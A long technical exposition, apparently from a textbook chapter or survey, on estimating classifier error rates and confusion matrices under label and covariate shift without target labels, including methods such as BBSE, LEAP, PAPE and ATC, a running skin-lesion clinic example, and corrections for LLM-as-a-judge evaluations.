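μᵢ = Σⱼ P(ŷ=i | y=j) · qⱼ, or in matrix form, Mq = μ.

The clinic can take M from the source data because label shift leaves the true-class rates unchanged, and it gets μ by counting verdicts. Suppose that the classifier calls 49.5% of the new images benign, 38.5% malignant and 12.0% artefacts. With b, m and a for the unknown shares of the three classes, the equations are

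0.90b + 0.10m + 0.05a = 0.495
0.08b + 0.85m + 0.05a = 0.385
0.02b + 0.05m + 0.90a = 0.120

Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates a and leaves 0.82b − 0.75m = 0.11. Because the shares sum to one, a = 1 − b − m, and substituting this into the first equation gives 0.85b + 0.05m = 0.445. Solving the two equations gives b = 0.5 and m = 0.4, so a = 0.1. With no labels from the clinic, Bayes' formula then gives the probability that a case called "benign" belongs to the class with share m as 0.10 × 0.4 / 0.495, or 8.1%.

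Lipton and colleagues call this method Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), because it needs only the classifier's outputs and works even if the classifier is biased or uncalibrated. Epidemiologists had described a forerunner in 1966. Lipton and colleagues' version uses the matrix of joint rates, so it gives the ratio q/p of target share to source share for each class. In the example, the ratios are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for benign, 0.4/0.1 = 4 for malignant and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for artefacts.

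### The whole table and the single case

The clinic can use the ratios to update every cell of the confusion matrix. *LEAP* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) observes that under label shift, each joint rate in the target data equals the source rate times the ratio for its true class. The table below shows the joint rates for the source data before the arrow and for the clinic after it. The nine rates sum to one in each case.

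| | Truly benign | Truly malignant | Truly artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called benign | 0.720 → 0.450 | 0.010 → 0.040 | 0.005 → 0.005 |
| Called malignant | 0.064 → 0.040 | 0.085 → 0.340 | 0.005 → 0.005 |
| Called artefact | 0.016 → 0.010 | 0.005 → 0.020 | 0.090 → 0.090 |

The clinic can read any measure off this table, such as accuracy or the cost of accepting every verdict.

The rescaled rows may not add up to the verdict shares the clinic counted, because a small batch never matches the assumption exactly or because the class shares came from a different estimator. The strongest version of LEAP therefore takes all the equations the table should satisfy, 16 of them for the 9 cells of a three-class problem, and searches for the table with entries between 0 and 1 that comes closest to satisfying them all.

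Volpi and colleagues tested their methods on 29 two-class and 24 multi-class datasets. From each they drew 1,000 test batches of 100 cases with random class shares, so the batches satisfied label shift by construction. This version had the smallest average error in predicting the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy was their main measure, and it is easier to predict than every cell of the table. They also compared the cells on a chess dataset with 15 classes, where this version's errors were spread more evenly over the table than those of the other versions, with fewer on the diagonal. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) reports that LEAP again performed best under label shift, but under covariate shift it did no better than assuming that accuracy had not changed.

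The same ratios correct the probabilities of a single image. Imagine 1,000 source images that all have calibrated scores of 0.97 for benign, 0.02 for malignant and 0.01 for artefact, so that 970 are benign, 20 malignant and 10 artefacts. At the clinic, benign images like these are 0.625 times as common as before and malignant ones 4 times as common, while the artefacts are unchanged. The group becomes 606 benign, 80 malignant and 10 artefacts, and 80 out of 696 is 11.5%. In general, if sⱼ is the calibrated source score for class j and wⱼ = qⱼ/pⱼ, the target probability is

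wⱼ · sⱼ / Σₖ wₖ · sₖ.

The corrected risk is above the 4% deferral threshold, so at the clinic such an image should go to a person.

The correction needs calibrated scores, and any error in them carries over to the corrected probabilities. Suppose images with a malignant score of 0.02 were actually malignant 4% of the time on the source data, and the benign share was lower by the same amount. Their risk of being malignant at the clinic would then be 21%, not 11.5%.

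Developers can calibrate for the new class mix without target labels in a similar way. They give each labelled source case the weight wⱼ of its true class, so that the weighted cases resemble a labelled sample from the clinic, and then adjust the scores until they match the weighted frequencies. Popordanoska and colleagues published LaSCal, a calibration method designed for label shift, in 2024. Volpi and colleagues used it to prepare the scores for a rival method of predicting accuracy, which fills the confusion matrix with average scores. That method was among the weaker ones in their tests.

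### Similar classes make the answer unstable

BBSE requires that the shift be a label shift, that every class in the target data also occur in the source data, and that M be invertible, meaning that no two class mixes produce the same verdict shares.

A violation of the second requirement does not show in the result. If the clinic also receives images of a fourth kind, the equations still return three shares that sum to one. The classifier's developers can check the third requirement on the source data. It fails, for example, if the classifier never gives one of its possible verdicts. In that case, Lipton and colleagues suggest using the average scores instead of the verdicts, or merging the classes that the classifier cannot separate. Merging loses the individual shares of those classes but can make it possible to estimate the others.

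Even an invertible matrix can give estimates too noisy to be useful. Suppose a weaker classifier labels 55% of benign images benign, 43% malignant and 2% artefacts, and labels 45% of malignant images benign, 50% malignant and 5% artefacts. It handles artefacts as the original classifier does. If ten in every hundred images change from benign to malignant, the share of "benign" verdicts falls by only one percentage point, compared with eight for the original classifier. To recover the class shares, the clinic has to magnify this change tenfold, which also magnifies the random noise in the verdict counts. With 1,000 images and M known exactly, the standard error of the estimated malignant share is 2 percentage points for the original classifier and 18 for the weaker one.

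The smallest singular value of M, σ_min, measures this danger. It is the smallest factor by which M can multiply the length of any change in the class shares. An error in the verdict shares can therefore cause an error up to 1/σ_min times as large in the estimated class shares. In the example, σ_min is 0.78 for the original classifier and 0.08 for the weaker one. σ_min is zero when two classes produce identical verdicts.

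Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound for the estimated ratios that depends on this quantity. With n labelled source cases, m unlabelled target cases and k classes, the squared error is, with high probability, at most

(C / σ_min²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m),

where C is a constant and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of ratios, which grows with the size of the shift. Here σ_min belongs to the matrix of joint rates, so it also depends on the source class shares. Even for a perfect classifier it equals the share of the rarest class, which is 0.1 in the example and would be 0.33 if the three classes were equally common. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise developers who can choose which cases to label to collect equal numbers from each class. They also suggest choosing the classifier with the largest σ_min, since this takes only source labels.

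Noise can also push an estimated share below zero. If the classifier called 91% of the images benign, 7% malignant and 2% artefacts, the equations would put the malignant share at about −1%, because the classifier is expected to call 8% of benign images malignant. Lipton and colleagues set negative ratios to zero. If σ_min is below a chosen limit, they treat the classifier as unable to support a correction and leave all the ratios at one.

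### Using the scores instead of the verdicts

BBSE discards part of what the classifier provides. An image with a benign score of 0.99 and one with a benign score of 0.51 both count as one "benign" verdict, although the second says much more about how many malignant images there are. Maximum likelihood uses the scores themselves. It looks for the class shares under which the observed target images are most probable, by maximising the average over all target images of

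log Σⱼ sⱼ(x) · qⱼ / pⱼ.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker gave a simple procedure for this in 2002. It starts with the source data's class shares as the first estimate. It then corrects each image's probabilities with the ratios of estimated to source shares, as in the single-case formula, and averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate. These steps repeat until the estimate stops changing. If the clinic uses the source data's predicted-class rates in place of scores, the estimated malignant share starts at 10%, rises to 22%, 32% and 37% in the first three rounds, and settles at 40%.

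Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the estimate converges to the true shares if the classifier satisfies the same invertibility condition as BBSE and its scores are calibrated as whole vectors. This kind of calibration means that among all cases with a given set of scores, every class occurs as often as its score indicates. Calibrating only the top score, or each class separately, is not enough.

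Experiments on synthetic data, handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10 compared the estimates with the truth after random shifts in the class shares. Maximum likelihood with calibrated scores had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than BBSE, with the largest advantage under severe shifts. When maximum likelihood used only the predicted classes, it performed about as well as BBSE, so the improvement came from the extra detail in the scores, not from the fitting method.

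That detail helps only if the scores are calibrated. Garg and colleagues split the error of maximum likelihood into a part that shrinks as the clinic collects more target images and a part due to miscalibration, which more images don't reduce. They also cite earlier experiments in which maximum likelihood on a neural network's raw scores did worse than BBSE. Maximum likelihood is therefore the better choice for a clinic with enough labelled source images to calibrate the full score vector, while BBSE is safer for a clinic that has only the verdicts or doesn't trust the scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes a method that updates the estimate case by case, but it also assumes an accurate and calibrated classifier.

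*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) shows that maximum likelihood also tolerates a small share of target images that belong to none of the known classes, such as scans of paper forms. The paper constructs estimators that such images can disturb only to a limited degree, which depends on how many there are and not on what they look like. The ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate is one of these estimators. The requirement of no new classes therefore doesn't have to hold exactly, since a few stray images do limited damage, but a common new disease would still distort the estimated class shares badly.

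### How far to trust the estimated shares

The 40% in the example assumes unlimited data. Suppose instead that the clinic has 1,000 unlabelled images and that the developers calculated M from 1,000 labelled ones, of which 800 were benign, 100 malignant and 100 artefacts. If M were exact, chance variation in the clinic's verdict counts would give a 95% interval of about 40% ± 3.9 percentage points for the malignant share. Including the uncertainty in M widens the interval to ± 5.5 points. Most of the increase comes from the malignant column, which was estimated from only 100 images. Even with unlimited images from the clinic, the interval would still be ± 3.8 points, because more unlabelled data don't improve the estimate of M.

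Uncertainty in M affects the deferral decision more than it affects the estimated class shares. The risk behind a "benign" verdict depends directly on the 10% miss rate, which the developers estimated from 10 misses among 100 malignant images. That count is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 18%. If only the rate of "malignant" verdicts changes to offset the change in misses, solving the equations again with these two miss rates gives risks of 3.8% and 16%. The lower risk is just below the 4% deferral threshold, so the clinic could know its malignant share to within a few percentage points and still be unable to rule out that accepting the verdicts is better than deferring. The developers should label more malignant source images to narrow this range.

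These intervals are for the malignant share of the population from which the clinic draws its patients. A clinic planning reviews for one batch of 1,000 images needs the malignant share of that batch. With M known exactly, the interval is ± 2.4 points for the batch and ± 3.9 for the population, because the population interval must also allow for chance variation in which patients are drawn. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, observes that researchers had rarely considered whether this distinction matters in practice. It matters in this example, since the batch interval is more than a third narrower.

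The bootstrap is a common way to calculate intervals without formulas. A program redraws the data many times with replacement and repeats the estimate each time. To include the uncertainty in M, it has to redraw the labelled source images as well as the target images. Volpi and colleagues applied the bootstrap to LEAP's accuracy predictions by resampling the test batches, and the intervals contained the true accuracy much less often than they should have, perhaps partly because they left out the uncertainty in M. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift*, have since proposed three methods, one of them Bayesian, that return an interval with the prediction.

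A Bayesian method treats both M and q as unknown and calculates which combinations fit the source and target counts together. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) does this and also assumes that similar classes, such as cars and buses, have similar shares and error patterns. It measures similarity from the class names or the network's internal features. The method gives a full range of plausible values for each class share, and its estimates for rare classes can use information from related ones.

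Kimura compared the estimated shares with the true ones by adding up the absolute errors over all classes:

| | MNIST, 10 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | CIFAR-100, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBSE | 0.038 | 0.112 | 1.62 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.010 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| Kimura's method | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.22 |

The 5,000 labelled validation images amount to only 50 per class on CIFAR-100, which explains why plain BBSE did so badly there. Kimura lists the procedure of Saerens and colleagues separately from maximum likelihood, although both maximise the same quantity, and reports an error of 2.10 for the procedure on CIFAR-100. Two sets of class shares can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so at least one of the baselines probably did not run as intended. Kimura also scores only the point estimates and the accuracy of the corrected classifier, so the comparison does not show whether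 the intervals contain the true shares as often as they should.

### Two classes and language models as judges

With two classes, the equations reduce to a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The test's sensitivity, Se, is the share of true positives that it calls positive, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of true negatives that it calls negative. If it calls a share μ of all cases positive, the estimated true share is

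θ = (μ + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is zero for a test that does no better than chance, and it corresponds to σ_min here.

The clinic could apply the formula by merging benign images and artefacts into "not malignant". On the source data the classifier then has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.923, so a 38.5% share of "malignant" verdicts gives an estimate that 39.9% of images are malignant. The estimate is slightly off because artefacts make up more of the merged class at the clinic than in the source data, which slightly changes the classifier's specificity. Merging classes is safe only if they produce similar errors or keep the same relative sizes.

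Researchers now use the same formula to correct language models that grade the answers of other models. The grading model, or judge, labels each answer correct or incorrect, and the usual report gives the share it labels correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how far this can mislead. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 will label 60% of answers correct when the true figure is 50%. They estimate the judge's two rates on a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also graded, and apply the correction. With n test answers, and m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

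[μ(1 − μ)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Only the first term shrinks when the judge grades more answers. The other two depend on the human labels and are the two-class version of the uncertainty in M.

In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels, intervals based on this variance contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw share almost never did. Lee and colleagues also corrected GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

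One could also estimate the true share from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge-based corrected estimate has lower variance than this, assuming the judge can grade unlimited answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the corrected estimate can have lower variance, and at that level it does so only when about half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another collection of model answers, GPT-4.1-mini did meet it.

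Prediction-powered inference is a popular alternative, and it often has a lower variance. Its plain form adds the average difference between label and verdict in the calibration data to the share of positive verdicts in the new data. This assumes that the average difference stays the same, but label shift generally changes it. In the running example, the source data contain 10% malignant images but 15.4% "malignant" verdicts, a difference of −5.4 points. Adding this to the clinic's 38.5% gives 33.1% instead of 40%. PPI++, a refinement that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines, starts from the calibration share and adds only a fraction of the change in verdicts. Any fraction below one would put the clinic's estimate below 33.1%, even closer to the outdated 10%. Lee and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that the plain method becomes biased when the share of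 correct answers differs between the calibration and test data, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate does not.

The correction doesn't help when a judge misses almost everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitors AI agents carrying out transactions and finds only about a fifth of the known types of defect. In one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Because μ is then zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

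Results are more dependable when the judge is accurate and the analysis includes the uncertainty in its error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviews of the same paper were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. To compute intervals, the study resampled the 82 papers 10,000 times and drew new values for the two rates each time, to reflect the uncertainty from having so few labels. Its main remaining assumption was that the rates held across all 65,704 pairs.

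Reusing a calibration set requires the same assumption. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that one set can serve for several graded models only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. The rates may differ if, for example, one model writes longer answers and the judge tends to accept long answers even when they are wrong. A similar problem can arise at the clinic if more of its malignant cases are of the rare type that the classifier often misses. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) offers a partial check, which is to estimate the class shares with several classifiers. Clearly different estimates suggest that more than the class mix has changed.

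## Estimating the rates from the classifier's own confidence

The equations in the previous section require the true-class rates to stay the same, which is guaranteed only under label shift. If the referral clinic's images look different, perhaps because it uses another camera, those rates may change. The clinic still has the scores that the classifier gives each new image. When the classifier calls an image benign, its "malignant" score estimates the risk of accepting that verdict. Averaging this score over all images called benign estimates the predicted-class rate without any labels from the clinic.

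### Averaging the scores

Let nᵢ be the number of target cases called i, and sⱼ(x) the score for class j on input x. The estimated rate of class j behind the verdict i is

(1/nᵢ) · Σ sⱼ(x), summed over the target cases called i.

Take five invented images from the clinic, all called benign:

| Image | Benign score | Malignant score | Artefact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
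| 3 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.888 | 0.080 | 0.032 |

The estimated risk of malignancy for images with these verdicts is 8%, twice the 4% deferral threshold. To fill in the whole confusion matrix, the clinic can multiply each average by the share of images with that verdict to get the joint rates, then use Bayes' formula to get the true-class rates.

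The estimate is right on average if the scores equal the true class probabilities on the target data, that is, if sⱼ(x) = P(y=j | x). The verdict depends only on x, so

P(y=j | ŷ=i) = E[P(y=j | x) | ŷ=i] = E[sⱼ(x) | ŷ=i],

and the average over a random sample of cases called i has this expected value. A weaker condition is also enough. The scores only need to be calibrated as whole vectors on the target data, because the verdict depends only on the vector of scores.

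Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) prove this for two classes in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, and also work out how far the actual counts may stray from the estimate. If the scores are right, each image called benign has its own chance of being malignant, and the number of malignant cases follows a Poisson binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of heads among coins with different biases. For the five images, the chance of no malignant case is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.91 × 0.75, or 64%. The chance of exactly one is 32%, and the chance of two or more is 4%. If all 495 of the clinic's "benign" verdicts repeated this pattern, about 40 of the cases would be malignant, with a 95% range from 28 to 51. The risk that a "benign" verdict is wrong would then be between 5.7% and 10.3%, and this whole range is above the threshold.

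*Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) also treats the cells of the matrix as random counts, for data with some labels missing.

A true-class rate is harder to handle than a predicted-class rate because it divides one random count by another. Kivimäki and colleagues calculate its full distribution for small batches. For larger ones, dividing one expected count by the other is accurate enough, with an average error below 0.001 for batches of 100 or more. In simulations where they drew the labels from the scores, the 90% and 95% intervals contained the true values about as often as they should, or more often.

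The scores in those simulations were calibrated by design. The intervals account only for chance variation in the labels, so they would be just as narrow if every score were wrong.

### How overconfidence hides rare mistakes

Suppose that the scores in the table are the true probabilities, but the network doubles its raw numbers before applying softmax. The order of the classes stays the same for each image, so the verdicts don't change. The scores become more extreme, and the averages change as follows:

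| | Benign | Malignant | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 0.888 | 0.080 | 0.032 |
| Overconfident average | 0.973 | 0.025 | 0.002 |

The benign average is now about 10% too high, while the malignant average is less than a third of what it should be. The three scores always sum to one, so when overconfidence raises the large diagonal entry, the small off-diagonal entries must fall by the same total. The expected cost of accepting a "benign" verdict appears to be 1.25 instead of 4. A review costs 2, so the clinic would accept verdicts it should defer.

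An error of this kind can have little effect on the estimated overall accuracy. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, averaged the raw scores of networks that detect one of three conditions in chest X-rays. On new images from the same collection as the training data, the resulting estimates were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for accuracy but 47 points for precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct. With two classes, precision is one minus the predicted-class confusion rate for positive verdicts, so the estimate of that rate was also off by an average of 47 points. If 4% of the verdicts are positive, an error of this size changes the estimated accuracy by about 2 points.

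The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by a constant T before softmax. In the invented example, T = 2 would restore the true probabilities exactly. On the X-rays, temperature scaling barely changed the calibration. Using a separate temperature for each class reduced the calibration error substantially, but neither version consistently improved the estimated rates.

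### Calibration when the inputs change

A classifier with perfectly calibrated scores on the source data can lose its calibration under covariate shift, even though P(y | x) stays the same for every input. Calibration only requires a score to match the average risk of the inputs that receive it. Those inputs can have different risks, so the average can change when the shift changes their proportions.

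Suppose that 1,000 source images have a malignant score of 0.02. Of these, 800 are sharp, with a true risk of 0.5% (4 malignant cases), and 200 are blurred, with a true risk of 8% (16 malignant cases). The average risk is 2%, so the score is calibrated. At the clinic, half of the images with this score are blurred, so the average risk at this score is 4.25%. That is above the deferral threshold, but the score is still 0.02. If the classifier gave every image its true probability, the sharp and blurred images would have different scores and the problem would not arise.

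Kivimäki and colleagues tested score averaging on eight datasets from TableShift, a collection of tabular prediction tasks in which the test data come partly from a different population. On ASSISTments, an education dataset, the calibration error rose from 0.3 to 31.9 percentage points after the shift. The precision was 51.3%, and the estimate of it was off by 37.5 points. On an unemployment dataset, the calibration error stayed below 0.2 points and the precision estimate was off by an average of 0.4 points.

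Across the eight datasets, the calibration error and the error in estimated precision had a correlation of 0.98. The paper calls its estimation errors mean absolute errors, but many are far smaller than the spread it reports for the same errors. They are probably averages in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, so the smallest ones indicate little bias but not necessarily accurate estimates for single batches. For the unemployment data after the shift, where only 5.2% of cases were positive, two standard deviations of the error in precision was 12 points in batches of 500.

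Importance weights can repair the calibration. The weight of an input is the ratio of its density in the target data to its density in the source data,

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

In the example, blurred images rise from 20% to 50% of the images with this score, so their weight is 2.5. Sharp images fall from 80% to 50%, so their weight is 0.625. Counting each labelled source image by its weight gives (4 × 0.625 + 16 × 2.5) / (800 × 0.625 + 200 × 2.5), or 4.25%, which is the risk at the clinic.

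The clinic can also apply the weights directly to the source confusion matrix. Each labelled source case gets the value w(x) if it belongs to class j and the classifier called it i, and zero otherwise. Under covariate shift, the average of these values over all the labelled source cases equals the joint rate in the target data. This estimate needs no scores, but it becomes noisy when a few cases have large weights. The 1,000 weighted images in the example give an average only about as precise as 640 unweighted ones would.

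### PAPE

Both uses of the weights require a way to estimate them. Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), which Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) describe in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, learns them from the data and uses them to recalibrate the scores. The method handles two-class problems and works as follows:

1. Take labelled source cases that the classifier did not see in training, and unlabelled target cases.
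2. Train a second model to distinguish source cases from target cases. Let h(x) be its estimated probability that x comes from the target data.
3. Calculate the weight of each source case as (n_source / n_target) · h(x) / (1 − h(x)), where the n's are the two sample sizes. With equal samples, a source case with h(x) = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.
4. Fit a function that predicts the true label from the classifier's score, counting each source case by its weight.
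5. Apply this function to the scores of the target cases, and average the results within each verdict.

The recalibrated scores serve only to estimate the error rates, so the classifier's verdicts stay the same.

Białek and colleagues prove that if the recalibrated scores deviate from the true frequencies by α on average over the target data, the estimated accuracy is wrong by at most α. The proof also covers joint rates. For a predicted-class rate, the bound is α divided by the share of cases the classifier assigns to that class, because all of the calibration error might fall on those cases. If the classifier assigns 10% of cases to a class, an α of 1 percentage point allows an error of up to 10 points in the confusion rate among those cases.

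The main test used US census data, with five prediction tasks in each of 50 states. Białek and colleagues trained five types of model on data from 2015, used labelled data from 2016 to fit the estimators, and predicted performance on batches of 2,000 cases from 2017 and 2018. After they removed small datasets and models that did worse than chance, 959 dataset-model combinations remained, with 36,557 batches. They also ran the methods on the eight TableShift datasets, where the shift need not be a covariate shift. The table gives the average errors in the estimates of accuracy and F1 score. Each error is divided by the standard error, the typical chance variation of that measure in a batch of 2,000.

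| | Census, accuracy | Census, F1 | TableShift, accuracy | TableShift, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.53 | 2.11 | 1.01 |
| Score averaging | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.79 | 0.77 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 0.75 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.52 | 0.67 |

PAPE had the smallest error in every column. On census accuracy, chance variation within a batch would give even a perfect forecast of the underlying accuracy an error of about 0.8, which makes PAPE's lead look small. PAPE's error exceeds that level by 0.17, compared with 0.24 for importance weighting and 0.28 for plain score averaging. The F1 results are more relevant to deferral because F1 depends on how the errors divide into false alarms and misses. Białek and colleagues did not report errors for the individual cells of the matrix.

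PAPE fails if P(y | x) changes. It also can't assign weights to inputs of a kind that never occurs in the source data, such as images from a new type of scanner. The weights become harder to estimate as the number of input variables grows, and Białek and colleagues say the method works best with few of them. This is a serious obstacle for the clinic, since an image has many thousands of pixels. The clinic could compute the weights from a few features taken from the network, but then the probability of each class given those features would have to stay the same, which is a stronger assumption than covariate shift in the images. Białek and colleagues call the extension to more than two classes straightforward but leave the details to future work.

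### Methods that predict only overall accuracy

Most label-free methods estimate only the classifier's overall accuracy on the target data. The simplest method takes the classifier's highest class score for each target example and averages these scores. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that this method beat more complex estimators in many synthetic tests with covariate shift, although the estimators' ranking depended heavily on the case.

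Average thresholded confidence (ATC), a 2022 method by Garg and colleagues, counts the scores below a threshold instead of averaging them. It sets the threshold so that the share of source cases whose highest score falls below it equals the share of source verdicts that are wrong. The predicted error on the target data is the share of target cases below the same threshold. In the running example, 10.5% of the source verdicts are wrong, so the threshold would be the score that 10.5% of source images fall below. If 12% of the clinic's images fell below it, ATC would predict 88% accuracy. Instead of the highest score, ATC can also use the entropy of the scores, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes.

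Garg and colleagues reported that ATC was two to four times as accurate as previous methods on image and language benchmarks. They also proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, as a later section explains. ATC did much worse on the census data, where Białek and colleagues measured an error of 1.58 for accuracy, barely below the 1.62 from assuming no change. For F1, its error was 2.97, higher than the 2.53 from the same assumption.

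*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) introduced confidence optimal transport, which matches the target images' score vectors to a set of labels with the same class shares as the source data. The mismatch between an image and a label is one minus the image's score for that class, and the predicted error is the lowest average mismatch that any such matching can achieve. Suppose a two-class problem has equal class shares in the source data, and four target images, all classified as benign, have benign scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Average confidence predicts an error of 25%. Confidence optimal transport must label two of the images malignant, and the average mismatch is lowest when those are the last two. The mismatches are then 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, so the predicted error is 40%.

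Lu and colleagues show that this method never predicts a lower error than average confidence does, which makes it a safer choice for overconfident networks. A variant with a threshold had errors up to three times smaller than existing methods. But both versions assume the class shares stay close to those in the source data, whereas at the clinic the malignant share rises from 10% to 40%. In Białek and colleagues' tests, the version without a threshold had errors of 2.10 on the census data and 2.80 on TableShift, both worse than assuming no change.

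The matching assigns a class to every image, but these assignments do not give a reliable confusion matrix. If the classifier predicts classes in the same proportions as they occur in the source data, the optimal matching pairs each image with its own predicted class, so the matrix would contain no mistakes even when the predicted error is large.

Distance-based checks measure how far the target data have moved from the source data, often using the network's internal features, and estimate the loss of accuracy from that distance. The estimate usually comes from a regression fitted to other datasets whose shift and accuracy are known, or to artificially shifted copies of the source data. Garg and colleagues warn that the relation between distance and accuracy can vary substantially between kinds of shift.

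Difference of confidences, a method from 2021, measures distribution shift by the change in the classifier's average confidence, where confidence is the highest class score for each input. In its simplest form, it estimates accuracy on the shifted data by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy. Białek and colleagues used a version with a regression, which had an error of 1.13 when estimating accuracy on census data. Its error for F1 was 2.56, about the same as assuming no change.

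The suitability filter, which Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2025, tests whether accuracy on the target data has fallen by more than a margin the user chooses. The filter computes features of the classifier's output for each case, such as the highest score, and uses labelled data to turn them into a probability that the verdict is right. A statistical test then compares the average probability on the source test data and the target data. The result is a pass or a fail, so it has no estimation error to compare with the figures above.

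Even a perfect version of the filter could mislead the referral clinic. Accuracy there falls by only 1.5 percentage points, so the classifier should pass a filter with a 3-point margin, even though its "benign" predictions have become too risky to accept.

Overall accuracy barely constrains the pair rates. At 88% accuracy, 120 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong. If the clinic knows only this and that 495 images were called benign, all 120 errors could be malignant cases called benign, or none could be, so the risk that an image called benign is malignant could be anywhere from 0 to 24%. Knowing that 90.9% of the "benign" verdicts are right narrows the range to between 0 and 9.1%, because the remaining images could be malignant cases or harmless artefacts. That range still includes the 4% threshold. The accuracy of each verdict determines the pair rates only when there are two classes.

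### A separate correction for each verdict

The methods above also tend to fit a single correction to all cases. *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2022) explains why this fails when some classes are rare. A network trained on such data often mistakes a rare class for a common one, but seldom the reverse, so it is too confident when it predicts a common class and not confident enough when it predicts a rare one.

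A classifier might give 900 "benign" verdicts with an average top score of 0.95, of which 89% are right, and 100 "malignant" verdicts with an average top score of 0.70, of which 80% are right. Over all 1,000 verdicts, the average score is 0.925 and the accuracy is 0.881, so a single correction subtracts 0.044 from every score. This brings the benign average to 0.906, close to the accuracy of 0.89, but lowers the malignant average to 0.656, further below the accuracy of 0.80. Separate corrections would subtract 0.06 from the "benign" scores and add 0.10 to the "malignant" ones.

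Li and colleagues made class-specific versions of temperature scaling, difference of confidences and ATC. In each, the classifier's verdict determines which temperature, difference or threshold applies. They tested the methods on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, and on a collection of skin lesions in seven classes. The synthetic shifts were distortions such as noise. For natural shifts, they used skin images from six other collections. The table shows the average error in predicted accuracy, in percentage points, with the single correction before the arrow and the class-specific one after it:

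| | CIFAR-10, synthetic | Skin lesions, synthetic | Skin lesions, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 5.7 → 5.5 | 3.9 → 3.7 | 12.1 → 11.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.8 → 9.4 | 4.6 → 4.5 | 15.3 → 14.7 |
| ATC | 4.6 → 2.8 | 3.4 → 3.3 | 7.1 → 5.8 |

The 18% reduction for ATC on the natural shifts, which the paper's summary highlights, was not statistically significant. The largest gains came in segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel and most pixels are background. ATC's error in predicting how well a network had outlined brain lesions fell from 30.4 to 1.6 points on a scale of 100.

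Even separate corrections can still leave the pair rates wrong, because when the class-specific difference method lowers the top score, it divides the amount equally among the other classes. For the five overconfident images above, even a perfect correction of the benign average would give a malignant rate of 6.8% instead of the true 8%, and an artefact rate of 4.4% instead of 3.2%. The clinic could instead fit a correction for each cell of the matrix, by taking the source cases called i and comparing their average score for class j with the share that truly belong to j. This would require enough source cases in each cell, and only 10 in 1,000 source cases are malignant images called benign.

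Two-class problems avoid this difficulty. Flühmann and colleagues estimated the full confusion matrix for them, using separate corrections for positive and negative verdicts. Their version of ATC sets a confidence threshold for positive verdicts so that the share of positive source verdicts above it equals the share that are right. The share of positive target verdicts above that threshold is the estimated precision. They do the same for negative verdicts, then fill in the matrix from the two estimates and the number of verdicts of each kind.

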